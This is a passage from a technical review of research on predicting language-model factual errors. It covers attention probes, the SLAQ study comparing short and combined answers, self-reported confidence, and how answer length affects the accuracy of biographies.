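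The other part of the method is attention probing, which Miftakhova and Zaytsev adapted from work on finished answers. A prompt with a long passage in it has hundreds of tokens, and only a few of them may bear on whether the model will go wrong. Averaging the activations over all the tokens dilutes those few. An attention probe learns a list of numbers, *q*, that determines how much weight each token gets. If *h*ⱼ is the list of activations at token *j*, the weight is

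*α*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *h*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*q* · *h*ₖ).

If three tokens have *q* · *h* values of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The probe takes the weighted sum of the activations and passes it through a logistic function, as KEEN does, to get a risk between 0 and 1. Training fits *q* and the logistic weights together.

### Results on short answers

The main experiments used five open models (Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-4-E2B) and questions from three public datasets. In SQuAD, the answer is a phrase in a given paragraph, Natural Questions consists of real search queries, and HotpotQA requires the model to combine several facts. For all three, the prompt included a passage with the relevant information and asked for "a short, concise answer". Many of the errors are therefore probably failures to read the passage properly, whereas a model usually writes a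 biography from memory.

The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the five models, for predicting whether an answer is wrong. "Asking the model" means asking it, before it answers, whether it can answer correctly, and using the probability that it says "no" as the predictor.

| Predictor | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, before the answer | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
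| Linear probe, before the answer | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Attention probe with single labels, before the answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Attention probe with error rates, before the answer | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Attention probe with error rates, after the answer | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Attention probing accounts for most of the improvement, and training on error rates adds two or three points. The linear probe is a fairly weak baseline, though, because it averaged the last layer's activations over the whole prompt, while the probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues uses the last token. The HotpotQA figures also call for some caution. For two of the five models, the scores with single labels and with error rates match to a hundredth of a percentage point, which would be surprising for probes trained separately.

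Error rates don't always help. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options, they lowered the attention probe's AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.74 to 0.57.

### Does a longer answer hide more of the risk?

Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that forecasts are most reliable when answers are short and constrained. They consider this limit structural because some uncertainty can't be resolved until the answer exists.

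A forecast made from the prompt alone can have an AUROC well below 1 even if it gives the exact risk of error for every prompt. Suppose the risk is 20% for half of all prompts and 80% for the other half. If we draw one wrong and one right answer at random, the wrong answer comes from the riskier group and the right answer from the safer group in 64% of draws (0.8 × 0.8). Both come from the same group in 32%, and the order is reversed in 4%. Counting ties as half, the forecast has an AUROC of 0.80. A predictor that uses the answers could in principle reach 1.

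It is harder to tell from the experiments whether length makes this worse. The only long-form test used RAGTruth, a collection of long answers that models wrote from retrieved documents, with one yes-or-no label per answer. Llama-2-7B is the only model tested on all of RAGTruth, the three main sets and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The attention probe with single labels had these AUROCs on Llama-2-7B:

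| Task | Expected answer | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes or no | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| SQuAD | A phrase from the passage | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Natural Questions | A short phrase | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA | A short phrase, from several facts | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| RAGTruth | A long text | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The forecasts get worse as the tasks become less constrained. The drop from SQuAD to HotpotQA probably comes from HotpotQA's extra reasoning steps or longer prompts. It can't come from answer length, because answers in the two datasets are about equally short.

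The RAGTruth results fit the explanation even less well. If the missing information were in the answer, a probe that reads the answer should do better, but it didn't. For the other two models, the AUROC was 0.67 before the answer and 0.60 after it with Llama-2-13B, and 0.65 both times with Mistral-7B. Miftakhova and Zaytsev take these similar scores as evidence that the prompt already contains much of the risk. But with scores this low, neither probe detects much. Using one label per text may be part of the problem, since the probe then has to detect a single false statement from a weighted average over the whole answer.

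Other methods that read finished long answers don't do very well either. Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70b, grade their own answers repeatedly or compare several answers to the same prompt. The best correlation with answer quality was 0.47 for long answers to ambiguous factual questions, 0.27 for explanations written for a lay reader, and 0.19 for news summaries. Most of these tests measured quality by a broad grade from GPT-4 rather than by factual precision.

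Miftakhova and Zaytsev did not train on error rates for RAGTruth because that dataset has no automatic way to check new answers, so nobody has yet tested their best method on long texts. A researcher could do so with FActScore by sampling several biographies per person and training the probe on the average share of wrong claims. *AGSC* (2026) comes close to having the data. It has models write five biographies for each of 500 people, but it scores only the first with FActScore and uses the other four to measure disagreement.

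### An earlier probe for many kinds of task

An earlier study reported much better results on 15 kinds of task, including summaries and dialogue. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) had Llama2-7B respond to prompts from more than 700 datasets covering these tasks. They trained a small neural network on the activations at the prompt's last token to predict whether the response would contain a hallucination, meaning false or unsupported content. Its predictions were right 84% of the time on average, ranging from 74% for dialogue to 96% for converting numbers.

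The labels make these figures hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues compared each response with a reference text on three automatic measures: word overlap, whether another model judged that the response followed logically from the reference, and whether generated questions had the same answers in both texts. They counted a response as good if it passed the logical test and scored above the median on the other two measures, and as hallucinated if it failed all three. Responses with mixed results, probably including a biography that is 60% right, fit neither label. If Ji and colleagues left those cases out, as the rules imply, the probe only had to separate clearly good responses from clearly bad ones.

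The responses were also short. In a test of running time, Ji and colleagues capped them at 50 tokens, or about two sentences, and one of the replies they print breaks off mid-sentence. One prompt, "Tell more details about the news" followed by a headline, did invite a longer text. For that prompt, the probe had to predict whether the headline dated from 2020, and so was probably in the training data, or from 2024, after the model's release. It was right 80% of the time, but the test didn't measure whether the details were true.

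The probe didn't carry over well to other kinds of task.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | New question-answering datasets | 73% |
| Question answering | Translation | 65% |
| Translation | New translation datasets | 74% |
| Translation | Question answering | 38% |

The last result is worse than a coin toss. By contrast, when Ji and colleagues predicted Llama2's hallucinations from Mistral-7B's activations, accuracy fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points on four common tasks. FacLens, the probe that Wang and colleagues moved between models, is also limited to one type of task, questions that ask for a fact. Probes like these seem to transfer more easily between models than between types of task, so there is little reason to expect them to work on a different type of output.

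A "long-form" answer can be as short as one sentence. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy, including from the last token of the prompt. Their long-form setting asked for a "single brief but complete sentence", which produced answers with about six times as many tokens as their short ones. The method doesn't need an answer key, but it wouldn't extend to biographies without changes. Ten sampled biographies would almost always differ in some detail, so each would count as a separate meaning and every person would get the same maximum entropy.

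### Asking for confidence before the text exists

The simplest way to forecast errors is to ask the model whether it can answer accurately. Its reply is often useless. When Ji and colleagues asked Llama2-7B this, it almost always answered yes. The probability of "yes" can be more informative than the reply. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that probability on short factual questions in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*. For Qwen2.5 models, its AUROC was 0.52 with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.82 with 32 billion. Fine-tuning can make the probability less predictive. After Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on new facts, all seven answered more questions correctly, but the AUROC fell for six of them.

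This is also hard for stronger models. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate their probability of success before answering. The average AUROC was 0.61 for factual questions, 0.61 for maths and 0.73 for logic. Estimates made after answering were better in nearly every setting, especially in maths.

One reason may be that models form most of their confidence late. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used linear probes to predict the confidence a model would later state. The probes accounted for about 20% of the variation at the last token before the answer and about 75% just after the answer. *CALIBER* therefore treats confidence reported before and after reasoning as different quantities. The first should reflect how often the model solves the prompt, and the second should reflect whether this particular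 answer is right.

A probe applied before the answer can predict correctness better if it is trained on the scores of a probe applied after the answer. For five open models, Kale trained one probe on activations from after the answer, then trained a second to predict the first probe's scores from activations before the answer. On factual questions, this raised the AUROC of the pre-answer probe from 0.70 to 0.73, while the post-answer probe reached 0.76. The training target is again a graded score instead of a right-or-wrong label, and all the tasks again had one final answer.

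No published experiment seems to have compared a model's confidence, stated before it writes a long text, with the text's FActScore or LongFact precision. The nearest result is from Miftakhova and Zaytsev, who asked models beforehand whether they could answer the RAGTruth prompts and got AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.55, barely above chance. Other studies use the finished text. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) audits stated confidence in biographies claim by claim. In *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025) predict graded scores for long outputs from the prompt and output together, with as few as 16 training examples. They note that work on predicting success in advance has mostly predicted only whether an answer will be right or wrong, because predicting a graded score is more complex.

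Anyone who runs the missing experiment on biographies will need to compare the model's stated confidence with a measure of the person's fame. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked models which of two names they recognized better. A model's ranking correlated at about 0.6 with how widely models in general knew the names, but had almost no correlation with its own record on the names it demonstrably knew. If confidence in a biography not yet written works the same way, asking the model might add little to looking up the person's page views.

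## The same fact asked alone and inside a longer question

A predictor built on short answers can fail on long ones because its scores are poor, or because the language model is right about a fact in one setting and wrong in the other. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, measured how often a model's correctness changes between the two settings. They asked 16 models for each fact alone and again in a request for five facts at once. They tested no predictor of short-answer correctness, but their figures indicate how well even a perfect one would do on the longer answers.

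### Five facts, two ways of asking

The SLAQ test set (Short-Long Form Alignment for Factual Question Answering) covers 600 topics from 15 Wikipedia categories, half of them from heavily viewed pages and half from rarely viewed ones. For each topic, OpenAI's o3-mini read the article and wrote five short questions, plus one combined question that lists all five. The researchers checked the questions by hand and found problems in 77 of the 3,600.

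One combined question asks when the first Punic War took place, how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was, and what he crossed Italy with. A model answers this combined question and also answers each of the five short questions separately, in a single sentence. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each fact right or wrong against a reference answer. A fact missing from the combined answer counts as wrong, whereas FActScore only checks the claims a model makes.

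A fact is aligned if it gets the same mark both times. Writing *S* for the mark when the fact is requested alone and *L* for the mark in the combined answer (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the alignment score is the share of facts with *S* = *L*. The marks in this example are invented:

| Requested fact | Reference answer | Asked alone | Combined answer | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the first war | 264 to 241 BCE | Right | Right | Yes |
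| Length of the wars | 43 years | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |
| The two powers | Rome and Carthage | Right | Right | Yes |
| The general | Hannibal Barca | Right | Right | Yes |
| What he crossed Italy with | War elephants | Right | Left out | No |

Four of the five facts are aligned, so the score is 80%. Two wrong answers count as aligned even if they differ, for example "20 years" and "60 years". (The reference answer for the length is debatable. The three wars add up to 43 years of fighting but spanned 118 years, so a model could lose this mark for a reasonable answer.)

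### Three facts in four get the same mark

The 16 open models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 12 billion parameters. Most got 30% to 50% of the facts right in either format, and all but the two smallest did better when each fact had its own question. Alignment was between 73% and 78% for nearly every model.

Much of this agreement comes from facts that a model got wrong both times. To show this, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues define a signed alignment score, which gives a fact +1 if both marks are right, −1 if both are wrong and 0 if they differ. The average was negative for all 16 models, from −0.01 to −0.51. For any single fact the score equals *S* + *L* − 1, so a model's average is its two accuracies added together, minus 1. It is negative whenever the two accuracies average less than 50%. The researchers call this their most critical finding and read it as evidence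 of systematic failure, but it shows only that the questions were hard for these models.

The narrow range of alignment scores doesn't justify their further conclusion that this level of consistency is intrinsic to modern language models and doesn't improve with scale. Two unrelated sets of marks will agree fairly often by chance, and more often as accuracy falls below 50%. If a model is right 45% of the time in each format, unrelated marks would agree on about 51% of facts (0.45² + 0.55²). At 25% accuracy, they would agree on 63%. An alignment of 75% is therefore better evidence of consistency in the model with 45% accuracy. Alignment must also rise once accuracy is high enough, because a model that gets 95% of facts right in both formats can have different marks for at most 10% of them. The range of 73% to 78% comes from small models on hard questions and shouldn't be assumed to hold for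 the strongest current ones.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) found in *ListQA* that requests for several facts remain difficult for newer models. They asked 34 models questions whose answers are lists of 3 to 10 items, such as the college teams that went undefeated over a certain period. Without extended reasoning, the best model scored below 37% on a measure that penalizes both missing and invented items. Every model did worse when the question also asked for details about each item, and much better when the prompt included the source page. The benchmark doesn't test the same facts one at a time, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from combining them.

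### What a perfect predictor would achieve

Suppose a predictor is always right about whether a model will answer a short question correctly. If we reuse its prediction for the same fact in the combined answer, the prediction will be right exactly when the fact is aligned, which is 73% to 78% of the time for the SLAQ models.

Whether this is good depends on how often a trivial guess would be right. The following table gives invented counts for 100 facts that fit the reported pattern:

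| | Right in the combined answer | Wrong in the combined answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when asked alone | 31 | 15 | 46 |
| Wrong when asked alone | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The perfect short-answer predictor classifies 76 of these facts correctly (31 + 45). Always guessing "wrong" classifies 60 correctly, so knowing all the short-answer marks adds 16 percentage points of accuracy. The AUROC is 0.76, compared with 0.5 for the constant guess. The predictor is also somewhat overconfident, since it predicts that 46 facts will be right and only 40 are.

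For the least accurate model in SLAQ, the advantage could disappear. Its two accuracies average about 25%. If they are roughly equal, always predicting "wrong" would be correct about 75% of the time, as often as the perfect predictor.

A real predictor isn't strictly limited by these figures, though, because it outputs a graded score. A fact that the model would get right in 99 of 100 attempts seems more likely to be correct in a long answer than one it would get right in 55. A score that reflects this difference could rank the facts in a combined answer better than perfect right-or-wrong marks can. SLAQ has one greedy answer per question and no confidence scores, so its data can't be used to measure any improvement.

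Marking errors also lower the apparent alignment. Gemini agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the facts in combined answers. If its mistakes are independent and equally common in both directions, a perfectly consistent model would score only about 88%. Correcting for this would raise the 73% to 78% range to about 81% to 87%. These assumptions are crude, since Gemini may make the same mistake about a fact twice and so hide a difference, but perhaps a third of the apparent mismatches could be marking errors.

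### The effect of new wording

SLAQ compares two prompts that differ in wording as well as length. Rewording even a short question can change the answer, and Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how often this happens. They had GPT-4.1 mini write several versions of each question and used automatic checks to discard any whose meaning had changed. People reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and judged that 92% to 98% had exactly the same meaning. The 13 models answered without random sampling, so changes in their answers came from the wording.

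Average accuracy on factual questions moved by only a few points, but many individual answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. GPT-4.1 answered 76% of the original TruthfulQA questions correctly, but got only 58.5% right under every wording.

Four of the models are close to those in SLAQ: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B. For 16% to 19% of the TruthfulQA questions, the mark these models received on the original wording differed from the mark they received most often across the rewordings. Faghih and colleagues marked answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If "incorrect" and "not attempted" are merged to match SLAQ, the share of questions with differing marks falls to 12% to 13%.

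So rewording a short question changes the mark about half as often as moving it into a combined question, which changed the mark 22% to 27% of the time in SLAQ. The comparison is rough because the questions are different, both figures include marking errors, and taking the most common mark hides some variation that a single rewording would show. But it suggests that combining questions accounts for a good deal less than the full 22% to 27%. A better test would have each SLAQ model answer two versions of every short question and use the disagreement between them as a baseline.

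### Later facts and runs of errors

In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth, or about five points per position. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute the drop to a growing load on the model as it handles several requests. If they are right, a short-answer predictor should lower its scores for facts requested later.

The order of the facts wasn't random, however, because o3-mini wrote the questions from an article and may well have started with the most prominent facts. Most models got 30% to 50% of all facts right when asked for them separately, yet accuracy on the first fact in a combined request was 51.3%. Since the combined format is harder, this suggests that the first facts were easier than average. The researchers report accuracy by position only for the combined answers. Accuracy on the separate questions, in the same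 order, would show how much of the decline comes from the difficulty of the facts, and shuffling the list would separate the effect of difficulty from that of position.

They also found that a fact was more likely to be right if the facts just before it were right, and less likely if those were wrong. They interpret this as momentum, in which each success or error affects what follows. But the same pattern appears when a model knows more about some topics than others, because several right answers in a row suggest a topic the model knows well.

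A toy calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model gets each fact right 60% of the time on half of the topics and 20% of the time on the other half, and no answer influences the next. The last column gives the resulting accuracy.

| Facts just before | Accuracy on the next fact in SLAQ | Accuracy in the toy example |
|---|---|---|
| The last one was wrong | 30% | 33% |
| The last four were right | 57% | 60% |
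| The last one was right | 45% | 50% |
| The last three were wrong | 24% | 24% |

The toy example reproduces the runs almost completely, and its mix of easy and hard topics is plausible for a test set split evenly between popular and obscure pages. The SLAQ runs are therefore weak evidence that errors cause further errors. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* reports only weak, short-range links between errors in longer descriptions of entities. The separate questions in SLAQ could again serve as a control, since a mistake on one can't affect the answer to the next.

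If a topic is simply difficult, a score for the whole entity, like KEEN's, would already capture much of the pattern. But if errors spread, a score computed before the writing starts can't account for them.

### Five requests are not a biography

The combined question specifies which facts to give. A model writing a biography selects its own facts and can leave out a birth year if its confidence is low, an omission that SLAQ would count as an error. The facts it includes may be ones it has fairly high confidence in, so their alignment with short answers could be higher than 73% to 78%. But the biographies that Min and colleagues collected contain dozens of claims, and if accuracy does fall with each additional fact, alignment could be lower in texts that long. UNCLE, another 2025 benchmark, also pairs short and long questions but is about how models express uncertainty.

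### Do both answers use the same parts of the model?

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. These models consist mainly of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. To find out which of these components a token in the answer depends on, the researchers set the output of one component to zero and recorded how far the token's logit fell. (A logit is the raw score that the model turns into a probability.) The importance of a component is

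importance = (logit before removal − logit after removal) / logit before removal.

They ranked the components by importance and added them to a set, starting with the most important, until the set recovered at least 90% of the original logit.

They then compared the set of components for the short answer with the set for the same fact in the combined answer. Suppose the two sets have 10 and 12 components, with 6 in common. The overlap is 6/16, or 0.38, as a share of all components in either set, and 6/10, or 0.60, as a share of the smaller set. Four more measures compare the importance scores, by value and by rank, for attention heads and for MLP layers. For answers of several tokens, they matched similar tokens before averaging.

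The test used four Qwen models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters and 240 facts, half answered correctly in both formats and half in only one. The average overlap, as a share of all the components, was 0.32 for the consistent facts and 0.27 for the others. According to the paper's introduction, a simple classifier using all six measures told the two groups apart with 78% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85, but the results section gives 76% and 0.81. With 240 facts, a two-point difference in accuracy is well within sampling error, and both accuracies are well above the 50% expected by chance.

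The method can't yet provide a usable forecast, because it needs both finished answers and the researchers had to pick out by hand the words in each combined answer that stated the fact. They also left out facts that were wrong both times, although these account for much of the alignment in the main experiment. The classifier may simply be detecting that the two answers contain different words, as they usually do when only one is right. Writing "241" probably depends on somewhat different components from writing "146", however the model retrieved the date. The classifier should therefore be compared with a baseline that uses only the two texts.

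### Lacking a fact and failing to use it

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues infer that a model doesn't know a fact if it gets it wrong both times, and that it has stored the fact but failed to retrieve it if it gets it right only once. The second inference is reasonable, apart from lucky guesses. The first is doubtful, because *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that models often have a fact stored and still can't answer questions about it.

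The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each model was given the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then had to complete the sentence or answer a question in that context. The fact counted as stored if most of the model's answers to either task were right. To count as known, it had to pass a stricter test in which the model, without the article, reliably answered four questions about it, two in the original direction and two in reverse. A model might, for example, correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig but be unable to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

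GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they answered without reasoning first, and 11% or 12% when they reasoned. Missing knowledge is more common in small models like those in SLAQ. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

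A score for stored knowledge, like KEEN's, can therefore identify many errors in a small model but few in one that has stored nearly everything on the test. A subject's fame may still help predict errors in the larger model. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed. Without reasoning, however, it could recall 85% of the stored facts from the most viewed pages and only 63% of those from the least viewed. All of these tests used short questions.

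Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether recent models can combine facts that they can state separately. They paired scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles and had Gemini write 2,925 descriptions that fit both people except for one decisive detail. For example, one question describes a prominent theoretical physicist who is a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, and asks whether this is Albert Einstein or Edward Witten. In separate conversations, the model also had to say whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. Correct answers to these two questions are enough to answer the longer one.

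The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, is the AUROC of a perfect predictor of whether each component answer is right. It predicts success on the combined question if both are right, and failure otherwise.

| Model and reasoning setting | Errors on combined questions | Both component answers right | Errors when both were right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 0.54 |
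| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.2% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 0.59 |

Even knowing exactly which component questions a model answers correctly is only a modest guide to whether it answers the combined question correctly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its low setting, a predictor with this knowledge would be right on 71% of the questions, while always predicting success would be right on 76%. Because the component questions are yes-or-no, some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses, so the table somewhat overstates how often the models failed to use facts they had.

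The failures seem to come more from retrieving the facts than from comparing them. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a common association, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, can override the detail that rules a person out. This remains a hypothesis because they couldn't inspect the models' training data. A simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the results, since errors were less common when the wrong candidate was more famous.

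These error rates can't be applied to biographies, because each output is a single name chosen from two options, and the researchers picked the pairs to be confusing. Like SLAQ, but with much stronger models, the experiment provides evidence that a model can state a fact when asked for it directly and still not use it in a harder question.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether existing error detectors could catch these mistakes, using answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Three detectors that read the model's activations had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66. Three based on uncertainty, including semantic entropy, scored only 0.53 to 0.58, because the model's uncertainty was often low when its answer was wrong. A fact-checking model given both scientists' profiles scored 0.99.

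## How length and sentence order change the accuracy of a long answer

A model writing a biography chooses which facts to include, what order to put them in, and when to stop, and each sentence depends partly on the ones it has already written. All of this can affect accuracy, but a predictor that scores an isolated question has no information about it. In biographies, the choice of facts seems to affect accuracy much more than early mistakes causing later ones. In long mechanical tasks, where the model has no facts to choose, early mistakes greatly reduce accuracy.

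### The same person in 100 words and in 500

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write about the same subjects at five lengths, from about 100 to about 500 words. The subjects were the 183 people whose biographies Min and colleagues had paid fact-checkers to mark, and 140 other entries, such as the Hendra virus. Only the subject and the requested length varied, and the model used greedy decoding.

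Factual precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. An automatic checker compared the claims with a Wikipedia page and, if it found no support there, with Google search results. On a sample of 786 claims from three models, it agreed with the majority of three human judges 89% of the time. The checker may therefore make mistakes about as often as GPT-4o does, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

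The four-point fall understates how much less accurate the later facts are, because the longer texts still contain the easy material. If each longer biography repeats the content of the shorter one and claims are equally dense throughout, the second hundred words must be about 89.9% accurate to bring the average down to 92.2%, and the last three hundred about 89.4%. The added claims are therefore wrong nearly twice as often as those in the first hundred words, but accuracy barely falls after the second hundred. A 500-word biography would contain almost nine times as many errors as a 100-word one.

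### Do early errors cause later ones?

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline: errors spread from one claim to the next, a long text is harder to continue accurately, or the model runs out of facts it learned well.

To look for spreading, they wrote each biography as a series of zeros and ones, with 1 for an unsupported claim, and computed its autocorrelation. For claims *k* places apart, this is

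*r*ₖ = Σ (*x*ₜ − *x̄*)(*x*ₜ₊ₖ − *x̄*) / Σ (*x*ₜ − *x̄*)²,

where *x̄* is the biography's own error rate. For a text of six claims with two errors, *r*₁ is 0.17 if the errors are the third and fourth claims and −0.58 if they are the second and fifth. Subtracting *x̄* removes most of the effect of some subjects being harder than others, a possible source of the runs of errors in SLAQ.

For GPT-4o, *r*₁ was about 0.1, and the value was close to zero at larger distances. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, *r*₁ was 0.18, and the value was also close to zero at larger distances. Even these small values may not come from errors spreading, because neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence. One claim may also depend on the other, as the description of the invented Halvorsen Prize depended on the claim that Solvang had won it.

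They also had a model falsify details in the first sentence of each biography, then let GPT-4o continue from either the original or the falsified sentence.

| Part of the biography | Precision after the original opening | Precision after the falsified opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

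The planted errors had almost no effect on the rest of the text. In one case, the falsified opening placed the radio host Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati instead of Cleveland, but GPT-4o's next sentence put his show back in Cleveland. The alterations were fairly small, though, since 83% of the claims in the altered sentences were still right. A text that starts with the wrong person might continue differently.

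Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length alone by asking GPT-4o for a section of 100 to 500 words on a person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on the person's career. They measured precision only in the career section, where it was 92.5% after about 100 words of early life and 92.3% after about 400. The position of a claim therefore seems to matter little for GPT-4o if the topic stays the same. This makes the growing length of the answer a less likely reason for the fall in accuracy from the first to the fifth requested fact in SLAQ, although the SLAQ models were much smaller.

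### Running out of well-known facts

The evidence supported the remaining explanation better. Zhao and colleagues compared 400-word texts on one topic with 400-word texts split evenly between two. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% when each topic had its own text and 88.3% when the two shared one. For early life and personal life, it was 82.5% and 85.4%.

Both sides of this comparison have 400 words on each topic, but the split side has them as two 200-word sections from separate prompts, and these sections probably repeat many of the same facts. The experiment therefore compares the first 200 words on a topic with the first 400. By the same arithmetic as before, the second 200 words would be about 84% accurate for early life and career, and about 80% for early life and personal life.

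Topic affects accuracy at least as much as length does. In the earlier test, a 200-word career section was about 92.5% accurate, while sections of the same length on early life and personal life averaged 85.4%.

Some of the errors added in longer answers, however, concern facts that the shorter answer also covers. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their explanation with two biographies of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru. They treat the longer one's claim that Kakru became chief justice in Andhra Pradesh in 2009 as an unsupported addition, but the shorter one also mentions that appointment and dates it to February 2010. The model gave two different dates for the same appointment, so this error is a change in the knowledge it expressed rather than a result of running short of facts.

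An invented example shows how much the selection of facts alone can change an answer's accuracy. Suppose a model could state 40 facts about a botanist. It has a 98% chance of getting each of the first ten right, 90% for the next ten, 75% for the ten after that, and 50% for the last ten. These chances are the same whether a fact comes up in a quiz or in a biography.

| Claims in the biography | Expected wrong claims, best-known facts first | Precision, best-known facts first | Precision, facts in random order |
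|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 98% | 78% |
| 20 | 1.2 | 94% | 78% |
| 30 | 3.7 | 88% | 78% |
| 40 | 8.7 | 78% | 78% |

The model would score 78% on a quiz covering all 40 facts. A predictor that learned this figure would be correct for the forty-claim biography but 20 points too low for the ten-claim one, although the model's quiz accuracy is the same in both cases. The predictor would also rank two people wrongly if the model had the same quiz accuracy on both but wrote ten claims about one and forty about the other.

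This problem affects any score for a whole person or prompt that ignores length, such as KEEN's or a pre-generation score. It doesn't affect a score for each claim, because in the example each fact is equally likely to be right in both settings. Errors that spread through an answer would harm that score too.

It is less clear whether models put some facts first because they have learned them best. Biographies usually open with nationality and profession, which are easy to get right, so GPT-4o may only be following convention. Zhao and colleagues couldn't look inside GPT-4o to check. One could ask for the same facts in an unusual order and see whether the model still leaves out the ones it gets wrong in a quiz. The reason may not matter much for forecasting precision, but if the model is only following convention, it might not start with the claims it is most likely to get right when asked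 for something less conventional than a biography.

### Asking a model about its own claims

Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, measured accuracy by sentence position and asked each model to judge its own claims. They grouped the sentences of each text into fifths by position, so the third of six sentences, at 50%, belongs to the middle fifth. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues had marked by hand, later sentences contained more unsupported claims, and a larger share of their claims were unsupported.

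Tu and colleagues used an automatic checker and found that newer models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, were also most accurate at the start of an answer. For two Mistral models, the share of unsupported claims hardly changed with position, but the number of unsupported claims still rose, which implies that later sentences contained more claims.

Running out of remembered facts can't be the whole explanation. When Tu and colleagues put relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt, the models made far fewer unsupported claims, but these claims still became more common towards the end. Tu and colleagues suspect that errors lead to more errors, but they didn't test this, and the results of planting errors in GPT-4o's biographies are evidence against it. The endings may instead contain different material. Gemini's biography of the journalist Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, written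 from such passages, ends by praising a legacy that still inspires journalists, and an encyclopedia article is unlikely to support that claim.

Tu and colleagues used three kinds of prompt for the self-judgments. The first gave the model a claim, such as "Lanny Flaherty is an American", and asked whether it was true. For the second, GPT-4 Turbo turned the claim into a question ("What nationality is Lanny Flaherty?") and a proposed answer ("American"), and the model had to choose between "True" and "False". The third added the option "None of the above" so that the model could signal that it didn't know.

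They then calculated two scores. Self-Known is the share of supported claims that the model judges correct, and Self-Unknown is the share of unsupported claims that it judges incorrect. The first two prompts gave similar results for ChatGPT. With the third, ChatGPT no longer judged many of the true claims correct, especially those late in the answer, while its judgments of false claims hardly changed. This makes the third prompt worse than the second at detecting errors, but Tu and colleagues regard it as a better test of what the model knows and used it for the other models.

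With this third prompt, even the strongest models had Self-Known scores of only about 50%, meaning they endorsed about half of the true statements they had just written.

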